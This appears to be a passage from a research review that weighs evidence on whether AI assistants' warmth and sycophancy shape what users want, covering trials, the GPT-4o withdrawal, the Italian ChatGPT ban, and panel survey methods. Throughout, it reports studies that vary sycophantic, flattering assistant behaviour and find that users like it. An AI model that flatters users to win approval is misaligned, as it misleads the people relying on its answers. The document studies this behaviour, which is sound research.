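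All these studies paid people or recruited them through paid panels. Payment alone can't produce a difference between randomised groups, but it can keep people in a situation they would otherwise leave. Kirk and colleagues' participants warmed to the cold assistant over 20 sessions, but a paying customer might have given up after two. In an open market, such people could leave before the assistant had time to shape what they wanted. The same applies to anyone in Ibrahim and colleagues' study who found the challenging assistant tiresome but wanted the completion bonus. The objection matters less for the single-sitting experiments of Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann, where people had little time to leave.

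**Older models.** The Llama model in Kirk and colleagues' trial was much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and Ibrahim and colleagues' studies in early 2026 used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A more capable assistant might be warm without being clumsy, which could move the peak of the dose curve or slow the loss of appeal. The evidence from newer models is mostly about short encounters. Shi and colleagues ran two five-minute experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6, and the combined results showed a large difference in later choice. Naveed and Fain used GPT-5.4-mini. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly varied GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time across 54 other models. Findings about agreement may therefore stay relevant longer than findings about warmth, but none of these studies repeated a trial lasting several weeks on a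 newer model.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Behaviour varied | Duration | Main outcome | Common choice test? | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | Relationship-seeking, five strengths | Four weeks | Liking, sadness at stopping, interest in AI companionship | No | Use changes liking, and warmth raises stated interest in companionship; how long this lasts is unknown |
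| Kirk and colleagues, single use | The same | One session, survey a month later | Interest in AI companionship | No | No detectable effect after a month |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, studies 2 and 3 | Sycophantic or neutral | One conversation | Support received, effort expected with other people | No | Agreement has an immediate effect on how people see AI and human support |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, study 4 | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | Three weeks | Inclination to seek advice from AI or close others | No | Exposure narrows the gap, partly or wholly through immediate appeal |
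| Ibrahim and colleagues, study 5 | Each person tried all three styles | Three short conversations | Blind choice of style | No, because nobody had an assigned history | Most people arrive preferring agreement |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic or not | One reply or one conversation | Quality, trust, intention to return | No | Agreement appeals at once |
| Shi and colleagues, OpenAI and MIT trial | Topic, and text or voice | 28 days | Stated choice of AI or human | No, because the choice was not between styles | Personal use makes people more willing to confide in AI |
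| Naveed and Fain | Objective, default, mildly or strongly sycophantic | One sitting | Respect, satisfaction, trust | No | People like an objective assistant less, and extra sycophancy brings no detectable gain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or increased sycophancy | About an hour | Choice of the same or a different chatbot | No, because everyone used both styles | No sign of demand for more sycophancy than usual |

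## Using model updates and withdrawals as natural experiments

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, and researchers paid the participants. Companies regularly change assistants that customers have used for a year or more, usually without asking them. Researchers call such a change a *natural experiment* if it alters some people's exposure but not others', for reasons unrelated to the people themselves.

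The date of the update has to be unrelated to any shift in what users want. If a company makes its assistant less warm because people have begun to tire of warmth, the number of companionship chats would have fallen even without the update. A date that a regulator or an engineering team sets for its own reasons is safer. Researchers also need some users to keep the old behaviour for a while, for comparison. They need to know which behaviour changed, too.

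### From a release date to an estimate

A study of an update takes seven steps:

1. Find out when the change reached each user. Companies often roll an update out over several days, and an announcement or a leak may come earlier.
2. Measure the change by running both versions on the same test prompts with blind raters, as researchers would before a trial. This has to happen before the company switches off the old version.
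3. Fix the group of users before the event. It might be everyone who used the old version at least weekly in the previous two months. People who quit afterwards stay in the group and count as zero use.
4. Choose a comparison group that the update didn't reach.
5. Check that the two groups were moving in parallel before the update.
6. Estimate the effect by *difference-in-differences*, which means subtracting the comparison group's change from the affected group's change.
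7. Repeat the calculation for *placebo dates*, on which nothing happened. If these often produce an effect as large as the real one, ordinary drift could explain the result.

Suppose a company replaces a warm assistant with a cooler one in one country but keeps the warm one in a neighboring country. These invented figures are the average number of companionship chats per user each week.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
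|---|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Comparison users | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−0.5) = −2.5 chats a week. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given −3, which includes a drop of half a chat a week that would have happened without the update, perhaps because the weather had improved.

The groups can start at different levels, but without the update they would have to have changed by the same amount, an assumption that economists call *parallel trends*. Researchers can't check this for the weeks after the update, so they look at the weeks before. If the affected users' chats had already been falling by half a chat a month relative to the comparison users', part of the −2.5 would be a continuation of that decline. The result also depends a little on the scale. The comparison users' chats fell by 6.25%, and the same percentage fall would have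 taken the affected users to about 9.4, which makes the effect −2.4. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

### Use and taste

The estimate of −2.5 measures use. On the first day after the update, the two groups have the same history and differ only in which assistant they have, so an immediate fall shows that people use the cooler assistant less for company, but not that they want company less. After three months, their histories also differ, and the comparison has the same problem as an ordinary A/B test.

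If the company later restores the old behaviour, the weeks that follow work like the post-period of a trial. A *restoration test* checks whether use then returns in full. In the example, affected users had 2 more chats a week than comparison users before the update, so if comparison users are still at 7.5, a full return would take affected users to 9.5. If they reach only 8.5, the months with the cooler assistant have had a lasting effect of one fewer chat a week. As in any post-period, some of that could be habit, so the researchers would still need a choice test.

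If users return fully to a warm assistant after a period without it, that suggests the gap changed little. It doesn't show what effect the earlier years with the assistant had, because someone who slowly grew fond of a warm manner and someone who loved it from the start would both come straight back after a week's absence.

Companies often restore an old version as an option, and the people who switch back to it are those who missed it most. The analysis should therefore include everyone who lost the old version, whether or not they switched back.

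### How OpenAI replaced and retired GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it, and later removed it again, so the case seems to offer both an update test and a restoration test. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculates from OpenAI's records that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. The dates below come from OpenAI and its staff.

| Date | Event |
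|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and accounts that receive it lose GPT-4o |
| 8 August 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o is back in the model menu for all paying users |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that sensitive or emotional chats may switch to another model |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o |
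| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except in some organisations' custom versions |
| 3 April 2026 | Those organisations lose it too |

The August removal was especially useful to researchers because it surprised users, who had no time to prepare or leave beforehand. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quoted OpenAI's release notes the next day. They gave no notice period, and old conversations opened automatically in GPT-5. The rollout also took longer than planned, so people still waiting for GPT-5 could have served as a comparison group if the rollout order was unrelated to how they used ChatGPT.

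But OpenAI changed more than the assistant's manner. GPT-5 was a different model, and ChatGPT now chose automatically how to answer each message instead of having people pick a model from a menu. The automatic switching broke for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). A fall in use that week could reflect GPT-5's colder manner, worse answers or annoyance at losing the menu.

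The restoration was an even weaker test. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users demanded it, so the timing depended on what people wanted. Only paying users got it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists their plans, which range from the $20-a-month Plus subscription to business and education versions. GPT-5 was also changing at the same time. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported a new choice of modes, higher message limits and plans for a warmer personality. Someone who stayed with GPT-5 might have been happy to lose GPT-4o or might have stayed because GPT-5 had improved. Paying users had been without GPT-4o for five days at most, which is very little time for tastes to change.

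Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o in January 2026, but this is weak evidence that the attachment had faded. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and if the figure covers all users, it includes free users, who couldn't choose it. People who did choose it sometimes got another model when they brought up something emotional, which was when many of them wanted GPT-4o. Some may also have moved to the newer models that OpenAI had adjusted in response to their complaints.

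OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February 2026. During those weeks people could save conversations, try other assistants or talk to GPT-4o more than usual, so a study that used them as the "before" period would have a distorted baseline. The usual remedy for this problem, called *anticipation*, is to end the baseline before the announcement. Longer notice makes the problem worse, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave users of another model, o3, 90 days' notice that it would leave ChatGPT. OpenAI also retired GPT-4o partly because most people had moved on, so the remaining users were unusually attached to it.

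One possible comparison group was the business, enterprise and education customers who, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, kept GPT-4o for another seven weeks inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. But people who use a tool for work or study are a poor guide to what someone who talked to GPT-4o every evening would have done if they had kept it. People who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT could also still find it elsewhere, because OpenAI offered it through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. When the model first disappeared, Willison suggested that some users might move to outside apps that ran it. In ChatGPT's logs, those people would appear to have stopped using GPT-4o.

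### What people said when they lost it

The August removal of GPT-4o set off a protest on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or creative projects. About 6% did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

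Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights nearly twice as often as other posts (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. However, Lai counts demands for choice as rights language, so the two measures partly overlap. The largest difference, among posts with words such as "forced", is based on only 31 posts.

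Wu followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, classified the 57,419 posts that were clear enough. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could be counted under two types of reason.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
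| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Posting peaked around the February retirement, when far fewer people were using GPT-4o than in August. The number of protest posts is therefore a bad measure of how many users wanted the model back. The average account also posted nearly four times in Lai's collection and ten times in Wu's.

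These posts are good evidence that some people were deeply attached to GPT-4o, but they don't show how the attachment arose. One user wrote that having to use a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person", which either shaping or selection could lead someone to write. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoyed gaining it, could lead someone who had only mildly preferred GPT-4o the week before to write the same thing. A designer whose carefully tested prompts had stopped working would also have to get to know the new model, whatever they thought of its personality.

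The posts don't record what the writers wanted before they first used GPT-4o, and they leave out everyone who lost the model and didn't mind. With other data, researchers could test some of the alternative explanations. If disrupted work explains the protest, people should complain less once they have rewritten their prompts. If people would object to losing any familiar model, withdrawing a model with a drier style should upset a similar share of its regular users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, so researchers could compare the two reactions. If GPT-4o shaped what users wanted, attachment should grow with use, but the same pattern would appear without shaping because people who never liked the model would have left early.

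### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by sending fixed messages to three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist had written 14 conversations of ten messages each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely person's attachment to an AI. The researchers ran every conversation five times on each model, producing 2,100 replies. A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several scales.

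| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at noticing when a person was in danger but less careful about giving advice. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled safety for a loss of empathy.

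The test does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-5-mini is not the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users in August 2025, and Keeman and Keeman used all three models through the API, without ChatGPT's own instructions. They also instructed each model to "be warm" in its system prompt, which could easily have hidden differences in the models' default warmth. They may also have tested a different version of GPT-4o from the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API model that matched the later ChatGPT version, and that the newest dated version still available is from November 2024.

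The scoring also has weaknesses. It came from software made by the first author's company, and no human raters checked it. The scale defines empathy as recognising, reflecting and validating a person's feelings. A reply can do all three in a clinical tone, and the scale doesn't cover other things users may have missed about GPT-4o, such as its jokes, enthusiasm or way of co-writing a story.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a difference because GPT-4o was less consistent, and people remember its occasional striking insights. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and users showed no such devotion to it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini. Their study included no users, so its data can't show whether either explanation is right.

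The study is still useful because it attempts the second step, measuring the change on fixed prompts, which the analyses of the protest left out. A stronger version would run both models inside ChatGPT in the weeks before the older one was retired. People who didn't know which model was which would rate the replies for warmth, humour and agreement as well as empathy. If they couldn't tell the models apart, it would be hard to argue that the withdrawal had changed the assistant's character.

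### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Better natural experiments exist, but they change whether people can use an assistant, not how it behaves. On 31 March 2023 the Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and lifted the ban on 28 April. Neither date depended on what Italian users wanted, and people in neighbouring countries kept access.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study programmers. It compared users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, using 16 weeks of public activity by 88,022 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To make the groups more alike, the study matched Italian users with others who had similar profiles and similar activity before the ban. The groups had followed parallel trends in the eight weeks before the ban.

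During the ban, the Italians' code output was 6.4% lower than the comparison predicted. Once they had ChatGPT back, it was within 1% of the prediction. This is a full return in a restoration test, and it suggests that a month without ChatGPT had no lasting effect on most people's output. Among newcomers to GitHub, output fell by 15.2%. Bonabi and colleagues write that these novices had not fully recovered four weeks later, but they also report that no group's output in those weeks differed significantly from its level before the ban, so the evidence of lasting harm is weak.

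Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out ways round the ban. They report that no rival general-purpose chatbot was publicly available in the three countries. Programmers could have switched to GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, so the researchers compared projects in languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They consider these drops similar, although some switching to Copilot would make the first one smaller. People could also have hidden their location with a VPN, which would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers found a similar effect in the first week alone, before many people were likely to have set one up.

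The length of the window made a large difference. Bonabi and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which compared the four days before it with the four days after. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. Four days may be too short for a change in working methods to show up in finished code. But even a month of data gives noisy estimates. In the longer study, the estimated fall was 7.9% in the first week of the ban, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth.

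The ban shows how losing an assistant altogether affects programmers' output. It can't isolate the effect of the assistant's character, because Italians lost ChatGPT's manner and its ability to write code at the same time. Output on GitHub is also weak evidence about preferences, because people who went back to their old pace after the ban may like ChatGPT less, more or just as much as before.

### A new feature for 945 households

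A company can also create a natural experiment by adding a feature. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT Search, which searches the web before answering. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied the change in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, using records of the web pages that American households visited on desktop computers. They defined the affected group in advance as 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account, and compared it with 429 households that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT.

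The records covered 18 weeks before the change and 25 weeks from its start, and there was no sign that the groups had been diverging beforehand. Afterwards, the affected households had 0.117 more ChatGPT sessions a week than expected from the comparison, or about one extra every eight or nine weeks. Their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo did not detectably change overall, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a rise or fall of three searches a week. Households that had searched relatively little before the change made 3.71 fewer searches a week, a drop of about 36%.

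The February 2025 change is useful because nobody in the affected group chose its date. A separate analysis in the same paper shows why that matters. Shi, Gu and Zhu followed 1,008 households from the week each began using ChatGPT regularly. Searches on conventional engines rose at first but had fallen by about 39% after five to seven months. However, a household may take up ChatGPT because someone has started a new job or is looking for one, and that would change how much they search even without ChatGPT. The researchers therefore don't claim that taking up ChatGPT caused the decline.

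The comparison group is the weakest part of the design, because Gemini users relied on a rival company that was changing its own products. If Google improved Gemini or its search engine that spring, the comparison households might have changed their habits for reasons that hardly affected the other households. The design also estimates only how a new capability affected use. The records contain no conversations, so they can't show how ChatGPT behaved towards users, and the extra sessions may just mean that ChatGPT had become useful for more things.

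### Companions that changed overnight

Updates to AI companion apps come closer to changing only the assistant's character. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai describes a case study in which users took this as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which people trusted a companion less after its behaviour changed. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to rebuild the same personality on a different service, while others mourned a companion they thought was gone for good.

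The people who rebuilt their companions clearly wanted something that outlasted the product. The product may not have created that want, since many may have come to the app looking for such a companion. To find out, researchers would need to have asked the same people what they wanted before they started using the app, and again before and after the change. They would also need a comparison group, such as Replika users who had never tried role-play, though those users probably wanted different things from the start. Following companion users over time is feasible. Wu mentions a 2022 study that tracked 25 Replika users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with it mostly developed gradually, but the study had no comparison group and came before the 2023 change.

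Even updates that companies describe as changes of style tend to include other changes. In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation and less likely to give long, bulleted replies. The same update removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code. A study of people who used ChatGPT only for conversation, and had never opened canvas, would avoid most of this problem, but its findings would apply only to people like them.

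Because GPT-4o stayed in the API, researchers could run a restoration test on its former users. They would recruit people who used to talk to it regularly and build a plain chat app that can run either GPT-4o or a newer model. A random half would get GPT-4o back at once, and the rest would use the newer model for three months before getting GPT-4o back. Any difference that remained after that, in use or in a blind choice test, would come from the extra three months away. Volunteers would probably miss GPT-4o more than most people did. They would also get back an older version than the one they lost, without the conversations and memories that many had valued.

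## Surveying the same people's expectations over time

The users who protested at losing GPT-4o could say what they missed, but nobody had asked them what they wanted before they first used it. A *panel survey* can provide this baseline by asking the same people the same questions several times, ideally starting before they have used an assistant. It can run for years and costs less than a trial, but it lacks random assignment.

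Most opinion polls draw a new sample each time. Suppose 40% of 1,000 people want a warm assistant in 2025, and 40% of a different 1,000 want one in 2026. The polls would look the same whether nobody changed their mind or 15% of people came to want warmth while another 15% stopped wanting it. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, would show whose preferences had changed and whether they had been using warm assistants or plain ones.

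A panel also measures a change in overall opinion more precisely than separate polls do. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 who took part both times. Treated as separate polls, the two rounds show that opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose by 11.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). Comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 12.5 points, with an interval about a quarter narrower (9.0 to 16.1). Opposition rose by 11 or 12 points among heavy users, light users and non-users of AI, so people's own use is unlikely to have caused the rise.

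Annenberg also found that the share of heavy users who expected AI to be good for the country rose from 23% to 29%, while the share of all adults hardly moved (17% to 18%). The rise among heavy users may reflect a change in who belonged to that group, because the centre sorted people by their current use in each round, and the group shrank from 546 to 483. If the people who cut back were the less hopeful ones, the share could have risen without anyone becoming more hopeful. Researchers can avoid this composition effect by keeping people in the groups they were in at the first interview.

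### Designing the panel

The first interview should happen before people start using an assistant, or within their first few conversations, because habits seem to settle early. Complete beginners are now scarce and unrepresentative. In Annenberg's summer survey round, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month, and 54% of these non-users expected it to harm the country, compared with 39% of all adults. It may be easier to recruit people who are about to start using AI in a new way, such as staff whose employer will introduce an assistant next month.

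Interviewers should ask separately what assistants will do, what they should do and what the person would choose. For example, suppose a user wants help with a message that will guilt a relative into lending money. Interviewers could ask whether most assistants will write it without comment and whether they should. They could then show the person two replies, one that just writes the message and one that writes it but raises a doubt, and ask which they would choose. A change in the first answer may only mean that the person has learnt how the products behave, while a change in the second is closer to what MacAskill and Davidson predict. *Neural Transparency* (2025) is a model for the first question, because its participants predicted how a chatbot would behave before they talked to it and reported their experience afterwards.

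People may accept something they would not choose for themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, regularly surveys people around the world about AI. Its research director, Agnew, reports that nearly one person in five finds a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable, and that more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough.

The researchers also need to know which assistant each person used, its version and settings, and what they used it for. People's memories are a poor source, partly because those who are fond of an assistant may overstate how much they use it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) checked people's chat records before following 139 of them for four weeks. The German research institute GESIS runs a panel, described in its *digital technologies and sampling*, that combines survey answers with records of the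 websites people visit. Even these records wouldn't show a change to the assistant's personality settings, so interviewers could ask for a screenshot of those settings at each interview.

How people join a panel also affects the results. GESIS found that participants it recruited through Meta's platforms used ChatGPT more than those from a general social survey, although the two groups differed less in their attitudes.

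Researchers should keep the wording, answer options and question order the same in every round. If a question has to change, they can give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new one to the other half to measure how much of any shift comes from the wording. They also have to keep people in the study. Annenberg kept 93% over four months. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues followed Americans through six rounds, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025 (*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*). In their third questionnaire, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Evolution of AI perceptions*, they promised rising pay and a $10 bonus for completing all six rounds.

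### PRISM and its return visit

The longest panel on how people want AI to behave began in 2023 with a project called PRISM. Before talking to any of the study's models, 1,500 people from 75 countries described the behaviour they wanted from an AI. The question they answered began, "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave."

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 530 participants who returned in September 2025, about 22 months later. (This study is separate from the four-week trial of warm and cold models, which Kirk also led.) The participants first talked to four unlabelled models, two of which the researchers had trained on ratings from the first round. Each person then saw their own statement from 2023, said whether it still represented their preferences, and could edit it.

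| Among the 530 who returned | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves very familiar with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |
| Asked for personalised guidance in their statement | 42.2% | 49.8% |

Three-quarters of the participants used AI more often than before, and only 4.0% used it less. Yet 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that their old statement still fitted, though 46.8% edited it. The researchers used a language model to pick out the topics in each statement and grouped these into 20 themes. Personalised guidance was the only theme that grew significantly. Requests for humour and emotional expressiveness did not grow significantly, nor did comments on whether an AI should seem human.

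The stability that Kirk and colleagues found is evidence against a large shift in stated ideals. Commercial assistants grew warmer over the same period, so if people had quickly come to want whatever they were given, more of them should have started asking for warmth. Stability is what we would expect if the sceptic is right that people bring lasting tastes to assistants.

The method, however, made stability easy to find. People tend to stand by what they have written, and agreeing with an old answer takes less effort than composing a new one. Of the 248 people who edited their statement, at most 42 had not agreed that it still fitted, so at least 206 made changes despite agreeing. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about half the length of a typical statement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a separate analysis of the 2023 data, gives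 the average length of the original statements as 40 words, or roughly 240 characters. Some edits only corrected spelling, while others added exceptions to a rule or an instruction not to act as a therapist.

A better test would have a random half of the participants answer again before seeing their old statements. Even then, short answers can miss a lot. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* treats the statements as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news and people's familiarity with AI can influence. Someone who wrote "be honest and polite" in 2023 would probably still agree with it after using almost any assistant for two years.

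The growth in requests for personalised guidance is also doubtful evidence of shaping. Participants edited their statements at the end of a session, averaging 52 minutes, in which they had repeatedly judged which models seemed personalised to them. The experiment itself may have prompted them to think about personalisation.

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return. Those who did were similar to the original group in gender, ethnicity and education, although the share aged 18 to 24 fell from 20% to 15%. This similarity doesn't show that views of AI changed in the same way among those who returned and those who didn't. If 70% of those who didn't return would have stood by their statements, the figure for all 1,500 participants would be 78%, compared with 92% among those who returned.

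The researchers also did not assign anyone's exposure between the two rounds. The usage questions they repeated covered familiarity, any direct use and frequency, but not whether a person's assistant was warm or blunt. Most people's use rose, so few people could show what would have happened without more AI. About 103 of those who returned had never used a language model when they wrote their statements, so those statements record what they wanted before any exposure. Researchers could compare their edits with those of people who were already regular users in 2023.

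### When measures of preference disagree

A panel that relies on people's written descriptions of their ideal assistant may miss a change in what they choose. The PRISM-X session shows how much the results depend on the measure. In each of four conversations, participants rated the four models from 0 to 100, ranked them and bid for a weekly subscription to each. They had a reason to bid honestly, because a successful bidder would pay the cost price rather than their own bid. Participants learned only at the end that there were no subscriptions to buy.

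Ratings and bids gave the same favourite in 72.3% of cases. The researchers also recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The favourites inferred from this behaviour matched those from the ratings, rankings and bids in only about 30 to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

The gap doesn't prove that people's stated favourites were false. Participants had been told to talk to every model for long enough to form an opinion, which limited how much their behaviour could show about their preferences. They may also have written more to a model because it had misunderstood them. The comparison also left out the 2023 statements, so it can't show how well a written ideal predicts what someone does.

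Researchers have a reason to follow every survey with a choice test that has real consequences and is the same for all participants. If people's stated ideals stay the same over two years while their choices move towards the assistant each person has used, the survey alone would not have detected the shaping. If their stated ideals change but their choices don't, they may have learnt a new way of talking about AI.

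Researchers also need to know how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed. Kirk and colleagues compared the ranking implied by each person's ratings with the ranking the person gave in the same conversation, and the favourite matched only 68.8% of the time. If 30% of people in a panel switched favourites between years, they might therefore just be answering inconsistently. Asking some of the questions twice, a week apart, would give a baseline.

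### Comparing people with themselves

Once a panel has several rounds, researchers can use a *fixed-effects model*, which compares each person with their own average. Suppose Ben has 10% of his chats with a warm assistant in the first round and 30% in the second, and his wish for warmth rises from 40 to 42 out of 100. Carla's share of warm chats rises from 70% to 90%, and her wish for warmth rises from 80 to 82. In each round, Carla's share is 60 points higher than Ben's, and her wish for warmth is 40 points higher. The model leaves out this difference between them and uses the changes within each person, where a 20-point rise in the share of warm chats goes with only a 2-point rise in the wish for warmth.

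The fixed-effects model removes everything about Ben and Carla that stays constant, such as a sociable temperament, even if it influenced which assistant they chose. The regression that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the WildChat data could not do this. But the 2 points still may not come from exposure. If Dan's exposure stayed the same and his wish for warmth also rose by 2, something that affected all three is the likelier cause. The model also can't remove causes that change over time, such as a bereavement, or show whether exposure or desire changed first.

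A *cross-lagged model* is meant to show which comes first, using a warm assistant or wanting warmth. It tests whether use in January predicts the wish for warmth in March among people whose wish was the same in January. It then tests whether the wish in January predicts use in March among people whose use was the same in January. *Tailored to you* found that participants disclosed more to the chatbot as they grew closer to it, and suggests this approach for testing whether the closeness comes first.

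*Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, a four-round study of Chinese students, explains a serious flaw in the basic version. That version assumes everyone has the same long-run average, so lasting differences between students can look like an effect of reliance on confidence. A newer version adds a *random intercept*, an estimate of each person's usual level, and tests whether someone who uses AI more than usual in one round is less confident than usual in the next. It needs at least three rounds.

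Lasting differences between people can be large. In *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy* and music students' engagement, they made up 38 to 47% of the variation in the three things measured. *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs* and distrust, a study outside AI, found that generally trusting people were much less likely to hold conspiracy beliefs (a correlation of −0.79). Within the same person, it found mostly carry-over, with an unusually high or low score persisting into the next round.

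The random intercept doesn't correct for a temporary cause. In this invented example, 100 of 200 people become lonely in January, and lonely people are more likely to use a warm assistant heavily that month. The wish for warmth is equally common in every group in January, but by March lonely people are more likely to want warmth from assistants in general, whether or not they used a warm one.

| | Heavy use in January: want warmth in March | Little use in January: want warmth in March |
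|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 42 of 60 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Not lonely | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone | 48 of 80 (60%) | 52 of 120 (43%) |

In this example, heavy users are 17 percentage points more likely to want warmth from an assistant two months later, even though use had no effect on anyone. Because the use came first and both groups were equally likely to want warmth at the start, researchers using a cross-lagged model would conclude that use had an effect. Asking about loneliness would expose the mistake. In a real panel, the researchers have to think of the right question before the first interview.

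Kirk and colleagues applied a cross-lagged model to the turns of individual conversations. When a model's message was one point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, the user's next message was 0.057 points more sycophantic. The link from user to model was stronger, at 0.151. For relationship-seeking, the figures were 0.074 and 0.139. This suggests that users influence how models write more than the reverse, but a turn towards a painful subject could make both sides friendlier without either influencing the other. The scores also measure how people wrote, which may not match what they wanted.

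### Stable answers, changing meanings

A person can give the same answer in two rounds and mean different things by it. For example, Carla is asked in 2026 and again in 2028 how friendly an assistant should be on a scale from 1 to 7, and she says 5 both times. Between the two rounds she got used to an effusive assistant, so a reply she would once have rated 5 now seems like a 3. She wants a much friendlier assistant than she did in 2026, but the survey records no change.

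Researchers can catch this by having participants score the same few sample replies in every round. If Carla's scores for identical text fall, she is using the scale differently. The PRISM statements have the same problem, since "polite" may have meant something different to someone in 2025 than it did in 2023.

Repeated interviews can also change people. Someone asked every two months whether assistants flatter their users may start to notice flattery and dislike it. Survey researchers call this *panel conditioning*. They can estimate it by adding newcomers in each round and comparing their answers with those of long-standing members of similar age and experience. Dropout may explain part of any difference, because the long-standing members are the ones who chose to stay.

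Age, period and cohort are harder to separate. A 16-year-old may want a different assistant at 18 because of growing up (age), because a scandal changed everyone's view (period), or because people born in 2010 met chatbots at school (cohort). As with sign-up dates, any two of these determine the third, so no statistical model can separate them without an added assumption. The year people start using assistants matters in a similar way, because those who began in 2023 generally met less warm models than those who began in 2025. Recruiting beginners every year at least lets researchers compare people with equal experience who started with different assistants.

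### Recent polls and panels on how AI should behave

Some public expectations already look firm. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 American adults in early April, 73% said AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people should vote, and 8% said they should. This seems to conflict with MacAskill and Davidson's suggestion that people who ask an assistant how to vote have only weak views about what a good answer is. But people can easily support a ban in a poll and accept the advice in private. Opinion was more divided on investment advice, which 39% would allow and 34% would not.

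In the same week, YouGov (2026) asked how much people trusted AI. Some 47% had at least a fair amount of trust in it for accurate information, but only 23% did for ethical decisions. Because different people answered the two polls, we can't tell whether those who distrust AI's ethics are also the ones who want to restrict it.

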